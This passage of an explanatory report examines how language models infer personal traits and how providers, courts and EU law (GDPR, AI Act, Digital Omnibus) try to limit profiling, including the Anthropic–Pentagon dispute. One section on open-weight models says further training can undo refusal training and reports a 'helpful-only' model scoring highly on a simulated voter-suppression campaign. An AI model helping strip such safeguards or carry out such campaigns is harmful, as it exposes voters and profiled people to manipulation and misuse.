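To enforce such rules, a provider has to detect violations. Anthropic runs automated checks on conversations as they happen and investigates some of them later. Anthropic and OpenAI also publish accounts of the misuse they have found. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a group, probably in China, that used ChatGPT to debug code and write sales pitches for a tool that monitored social media for posts about protests. The group claimed to send the results to the Chinese security services. OpenAI closed its accounts.

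In October 2025 OpenAI reported banning another user who had asked for help with a proposal to compare travel bookings with police records and give warnings about Uyghurs whom the authorities considered high-risk. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) mentions a criminal who used Claude to turn data stolen from infected computers into profiles of the victims.

These reports show that providers sometimes catch serious misuse, but not what share of it they catch. The people who wrote sales pitches and proposals had described their purpose in the conversation. A landlord who asks for a rating reveals much less about their purpose, and can open a new account if the provider closes the old one. To catch more such users, a provider would have to examine private conversations more closely and infer what kind of person is typing, which would mean profiling its own customers.

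### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A provider can hurt a small firm by closing its account, but a government can retaliate. In early 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense fell out over the military's use of Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department refused restrictions and wanted to use it for any lawful purpose.

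The dispute over surveillance was partly about trait inference. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The department said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that it had no interest in doing it. Both statements can be true, because a profile built from purchased records may be legal even if most people would call it surveillance.

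The department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

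Anthropic kept its limits but could not make the department accept them. The appeals ruling makes it riskier for other providers to insist on limits, because a provider needs some continuing influence over its model to enforce a usage policy, and the court treated that influence as a reason to distrust the supplier. A government that dislikes one company's terms can also buy from another. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as the talks with Anthropic collapsed, and said that it too ruled out domestic mass surveillance. Outsiders can't easily check how the department interprets that promise.

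### Models that anyone can download

Once people download an open-weight model, its developer can't monitor them or close their accounts. The developer can forbid profiling in the licence or stop offering the model, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

Refusal training stays with a downloaded model, but anyone who has the model can undo much of it with further training. Anthropic's tests show how much ability a model can keep after it's trained to refuse. For research, Anthropic keeps "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have had less training to avoid harm. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored 29.5 out of 32 on running a simulated social media campaign to discourage people from voting, a task that the finished model refused. Anthropic doesn't release that version, but anyone with the necessary skill can make something similar from an open-weight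 model.

People who want to infer traits may not need to get around a model's refusals, because Llama 2 never refused the profiling prompt. The social media monitoring tool that OpenAI reported seems to have run at least partly on a Llama model. OpenAI could stop the group behind the tool from using ChatGPT to improve it, but it couldn't switch the tool off.

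## Rules on data, inferences and decisions

A provider can't control a downloaded model, but the GDPR still applies to any "controller", meaning whoever decides why and how to process personal data, whichever model they use and wherever it runs. Public posts count as personal data if somebody can identify the writer. The GDPR applies as soon as a controller collects the posts, even if no score has harmed anyone. FPF notes that scoring the AI Act doesn't ban must still comply with the GDPR.

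The GDPR has no general ban on profiling, but it restricts which data a controller may use, gives extra protection to some kinds of information and limits fully automated decisions. These rules are hard to apply to the letting agency that had a chatbot rate applicants on their public posts, because neither the chatbot's provider nor the rejected applicants can easily see what the agency is doing.

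### Which data a profiler may use

Under the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation (Article 5(1)(b)), an organisation must collect personal data for a specific, legitimate purpose and may not then use them for an incompatible one. Compatibility depends on how closely the two purposes are linked, the context in which the organisation collected the data, how sensitive the data are, and how the new use could affect the person. FPF thinks scoring people on data from an unrelated context may break the principle, especially if the people scored could not have foreseen it.

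Purpose limitation would make it hard for a forum to sell its members' posts to a firm that rates tenants, because the forum collected them to run discussions. It would restrict a letting agency less if the agency collected the posts itself, because the agency could declare vetting applicants as its purpose.

The agency would still need a legal ground for using the posts. Consent is a weak one, because someone who needs a flat can hardly refuse. The agency would probably claim a "legitimate interest" in finding reliable tenants, which counts only if the processing is necessary and the applicants' interests don't outweigh the agency's. That claim should fail, because the agency could ask for proof of income and a reference from the last landlord instead. But the agency makes this assessment itself, and nobody checks it unless an applicant complains.

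The GDPR also requires the agency to tell applicants, normally within a month, that it has collected their posts and why. Few other rules would help a rejected applicant as much, but an agency that ignores this one is unlikely to be caught unless an employee reports it.

Public bodies have broken these rules too. FPF describes a register in which the Dutch tax authority recorded suspicions of fraud, based on information from its own systems, other authorities and third parties. The Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority had no legal basis for the register and had not defined its purpose well enough.

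Lawmakers can also ban a specific source of data. The Consumer Credit Directive, for example, bars lenders from using data from social networks. An inspector enforcing this rule doesn't have to decide whether a borrower's posts are relevant or whether a chatbot rated them accurately.

The directive's weakness is its narrow scope. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, but not mortgages or tenancies. Lenders may still examine a borrower's spending, and payments to a clinic or a political party can reveal as much as a social media post.

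### Sensitive facts that nobody stated

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the processing of "special categories" of data, including data that reveal someone's ethnicity, political opinions, religion, health or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-184/20 that this also covers facts that people can only deduce. A Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online, which could include the name of a spouse or partner. The Court held that publishing such a name counts as processing sensitive data because readers can deduce the person's sexual orientation from it.

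The ruling matters for language models because they make such deductions from much weaker clues. The consultancy that labels a million people left-wing or right-wing breaks no ban in Article 5 of the AI Act, but it is processing data about political opinions, so it needs an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR. It could ask everybody for explicit consent, which is hardly practical, or use opinions that people have "manifestly made public". Someone who writes "I always vote Labour" on an open forum has probably done that, but someone who only writes about Teslas has not.

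In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court held that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, so the consultancy couldn't defend itself by pointing out that many of its labels are wrong.

The reach of the 2022 ruling is less clear. GPT-4o could distinguish Republicans from Democrats fairly well using their comments on non-political topics. If text is sensitive whenever a model could deduce a sensitive fact from it, almost any long posting history is sensitive, and every forum would need an exception to store its members' comments. A narrower reading would apply Article 9 only to controllers who set out to learn the sensitive fact or are likely to reveal it. The Court has ruled on partners' names, website visits and medicine orders, but these cases don't settle the question for ordinary comments.

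Article 9's special categories also leave out many traits that matter to a landlord or an employer, such as conscientiousness, reliability, income, debt and age.

### A right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, argue that data protection law gives people too little control over what others conclude about them. They cite a 2014 case in which the Court of Justice held that the legal analysis in a residence permit file was not itself personal data, so the applicant had no right to see it under data protection law.

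They propose a new right covering high-risk inferences. These are inferences that invade privacy or damage a reputation, or that are hard to verify but affect important decisions. Before using such an inference, a controller would have to explain:

1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference,
2. why the inference is acceptable and relevant to the purpose or decision,
3. whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

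The person could then challenge an inference that seemed unreasonable.

The letting agency would struggle with all three requirements, especially the third, because it has no evidence that a chatbot's ratings predict who pays the rent. Even for personality, which researchers have studied much more, estimates from ordinary posts are weak. An employer who correctly inferred a pregnancy from shopping records could satisfy the third requirement but not the first two. The proposal therefore covers both wrong scores and accurate ones that reveal private facts, and it would apply to traits that Article 9 leaves out.

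Wachter and Mittelstadt's right, which remains a proposal, would be difficult to enforce against users of general chatbots. A company that trains a classifier has test results to show an authority, while the agency has only the chatbot's replies. Evidence about one model may not apply to the next, as the conflicting results on depression show. The agency would also write its own justification, as it does when it claims a legitimate interest.

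### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, including profiling, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, people can usually ask for a human to intervene and contest the decision.

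The word "solely" seemed to let companies avoid the rule by having one produce a score and another make the decision. The Court of Justice closed much of this gap in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A woman in Germany had been refused a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, sent the bank a score estimating how likely she was to repay. She asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but kept the details secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

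FPF explains that SCHUFA had placed the loan applicant in a group of people with similar characteristics and predicted her conduct from theirs. The Court held that this was profiling, and that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the rules on automated decisions would not have applied to SCHUFA, because it made no decision, and the bank could not have explained a score it hadn't calculated.

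A firm that sold ratings of tenants based on their posts would be in much the same position as SCHUFA. If letting agencies relied heavily on its ratings, the firm would itself be making automated decisions and would need one of the exceptions. The provider of a general chatbot probably wouldn't be making such decisions, because it doesn't sell scores for that purpose and may not know that its output leads to a decision.

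An agency that uses the chatbot directly both produces the rating and makes the decision. If an employee rejects everyone rated below 5 without looking further, Article 22 very likely applies. If the employee also reads the posts and sometimes disagrees with the chatbot, Article 22 probably doesn't apply, even though the rating may have influenced every rejection.

### Explaining how a model reached its rating

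In case C-203/22, an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court of Justice held in February 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complex formula is not enough, but it might be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their data had been different. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's.

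A chatbot can easily produce text that looks like such an explanation, for example that an applicant seems unreliable because they often complain about their employers. But the stated reason may not be the real one, so the agency couldn't honestly present it as the procedure "actually" used.

The agency could come closer by removing or changing some of the posts and asking for the rating again. If the rating rises from 4 to 7 without the complaints about employers, the applicant learns that those complaints probably lowered it. This works less well with a long history, because the remaining posts repeat the same clues. The agency would therefore have to test whole themes instead of single posts. It would also have to repeat each test in case the rating varies by chance.

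The right to this explanation depends on Article 22. If an employee really makes the decisions, the agency may have to give the applicant a copy of the data it holds, possibly including the rating, but not an explanation of the logic behind the rating.

### Binding a model to its purpose

In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, the philosopher Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Ruschemeier propose restricting what people may do with a trained model. They imagine medical researchers training a model to detect depression from the voices of psychiatric patients who volunteered. The model could help doctors, but an insurer or a company that evaluates job interviews could use it to reject applicants.

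The GDPR may not prevent a model trained on patients' recordings from being used to judge job applicants. It doesn't cover anonymous data, so if the researchers anonymise the recordings, purpose limitation no longer applies, and the model itself may count as anonymous. In an interview in heise online's *AI models*, Mühlhoff points out that such a model can make predictions about people who were never in the data. Anonymisation therefore protects the patients but not the job applicants. Nor can the patients consent on behalf of everyone the model might later be used to judge.

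The proposal has two versions. The first lets people train, use and pass on a model only for the purposes its training data was collected for. The second restricts only training, and requires the model's purpose to be compatible with the purpose the data was collected for.

Both versions are hard to apply to a general-purpose model. People wrote the text on the web for many purposes, but rarely to train a chatbot. Taken strictly, the proposal would make general models illegal. If "answering questions" counts as a purpose, it would allow almost anything, including rating tenants. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's summary of the proposal doesn't address models that have no single purpose. In the interview, Ruschemeier says that large companies should have to prove where their training data came from, which would help to enforce the proposal but wouldn't define a general model's purpose.

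The proposal would work better for specialised versions of general models, such as the GPT-4.1 mini that researchers fine-tuned on interviews to estimate personality. Under the strict version of the proposal, a recruiter could not use the fine-tuned model, because participants gave the interviews for research. The recruiter could still use the ordinary model, which is much less accurate.

Lawmakers could also require a declared purpose for each product built on a general model. A software firm would declare, for example, that its product answers customers' questions, and an authority could act if the firm sold it for rating tenants. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier suggest that the AI Act's planned database of high-risk systems could be a starting point for supervision.

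Lawmakers could also list forbidden purposes. Ruschemeier explains that the European Health Data Space, the EU's system for sharing health records, prohibits using the records for advertising or for credit and insurance contracts. Applied to a general model, either approach would be much like a ban on uses and as hard to enforce against a landlord using a chatbot.

Ruschemeier argues that models are easier to regulate than data because building them requires a lot of infrastructure. That is true of training the largest models, but not of copying an open-weight model or training a small classifier on a few hundred recordings.

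### Which inferences people accept

Few studies have asked people what they think of a language model's inferences about them. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, built a tool that reads a person's exported ChatGPT history, infers things the person never stated and shows which messages each inference came from. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users in the United States tried it on their own histories, and each rated about twelve inferences. They picked half of these themselves, and the tool had flagged the other half as especially sensitive.

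Participants were more curious than upset. Their average comfort with the 215 inferences was 4.0 out of 5, although 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. They were much less comfortable with other companies using the inferences:

| Type of inference | ChatGPT's provider, to improve conversations | Advertisers, to target advertisements | Other companies' tools, to act for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
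| All types | 3.75 | 2.58 | 2.34 |
| Interests | 4.17 | 2.89 | 2.61 |
| Relationships | 3.11 | 2.09 | 2.03 |

Even the nine participants most concerned about privacy gave the provider 3.56 on average. Several reasoned that they had chosen to deal with the provider but not with the others. Some feared that advertisers would exploit their weak points, such as health problems.

Participants did not always accept accurate inferences. They rated 166 of the inferences as accurate, but thought 23 of those were not useful for the system to know. They were uncomfortable with 22 inferences that were wrong and 15 that were right. Inferences that were both intrusive and surprising had the lowest average comfort, at 1.74.

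Participants also objected when the tool ignored why they had written something. One had pasted in a job description, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about that person. Another had been brainstorming for a course, and the tool inferred an interest in acting. Their objection is close to the idea behind purpose limitation, and a rule that required only accuracy would not have satisfied them.

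The study is small, and its participants were mostly young and very familiar with AI. The questionnaire paired each recipient with one use, so it can't show whether people objected to advertisers having the inferences or to their use for advertising. Participants didn't rate inferences by landlords or employers, or inferences from public posts. People who dislike advertisers using inferences about them seem unlikely to welcome a landlord doing so.

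Monteiro and colleagues suggest letting users accept or reject each new inference, correct it, set an expiry date for it and approve each company that receives it. These controls would suit an assistant that builds a profile of its own user, but they wouldn't help a rejected tenant who never used the chatbot that rated them.

### The EU's 2026 changes

The EU is revising the GDPR through the Digital Omnibus, a package the European Commission proposed in November 2025. It is not yet law, so the GDPR rules described above still apply. The member states agreed their position in October 2026, and Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reported that the European Parliament should agree its own by February. But on 7 December the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported, in *Digital Omnibus*, that Parliament had paused its negotiations because its largest political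 group was split.

According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the Commission had proposed that data need not count as personal just because somebody could use them to identify a person. The member states rejected this change, one of the Commission's largest, and kept the existing definition, which depends on the means of identification somebody is reasonably likely to use. Language models may make this definition cover more data, since agents can now name many pseudonymous forum users cheaply. A company can no longer easily argue that identifying them would take too much effort.

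The Commission also wanted to relax Article 22 so that companies could use the exception for contracts even if a human could make the decision instead. *The Digital Omnibus*, by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports that an early draft by the member states dropped this change. White mentions no change to Article 22 in the October position.

Under the proposal, AI developers could keep sensitive data left in their training sets or models by accident if removing them would take disproportionate effort. EDRi (2026) warned that this would also weaken protection for inferred sensitive data. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May, excludes sensitive data that a system collects through prompts, so the exception probably wouldn't help a landlord who pastes in an applicant's posts.

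The change to legitimate interests could help the letting agency most. *AI* (2026), by the privacy group noyb, argues that the October text would make almost any use of personal data "in the context of AI" lawful, including old chats and social media posts. Under the more cautious May draft, developing and using AI may serve a legitimate interest "where appropriate", unless people's rights outweigh it, and uses prohibited by other laws would stay prohibited. If noyb is right about the final wording, the agency could claim a legitimate interest just because it used a chatbot, and the ban on social scoring would matter more.

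The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act, already in force, include a legal basis for using sensitive data to detect bias, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital laws. A company that sells ratings of people needs to know some people's ethnicity to check whether its ratings are wrong more often for one ethnic group, and Article 9 of the GDPR could otherwise have prevented that check.
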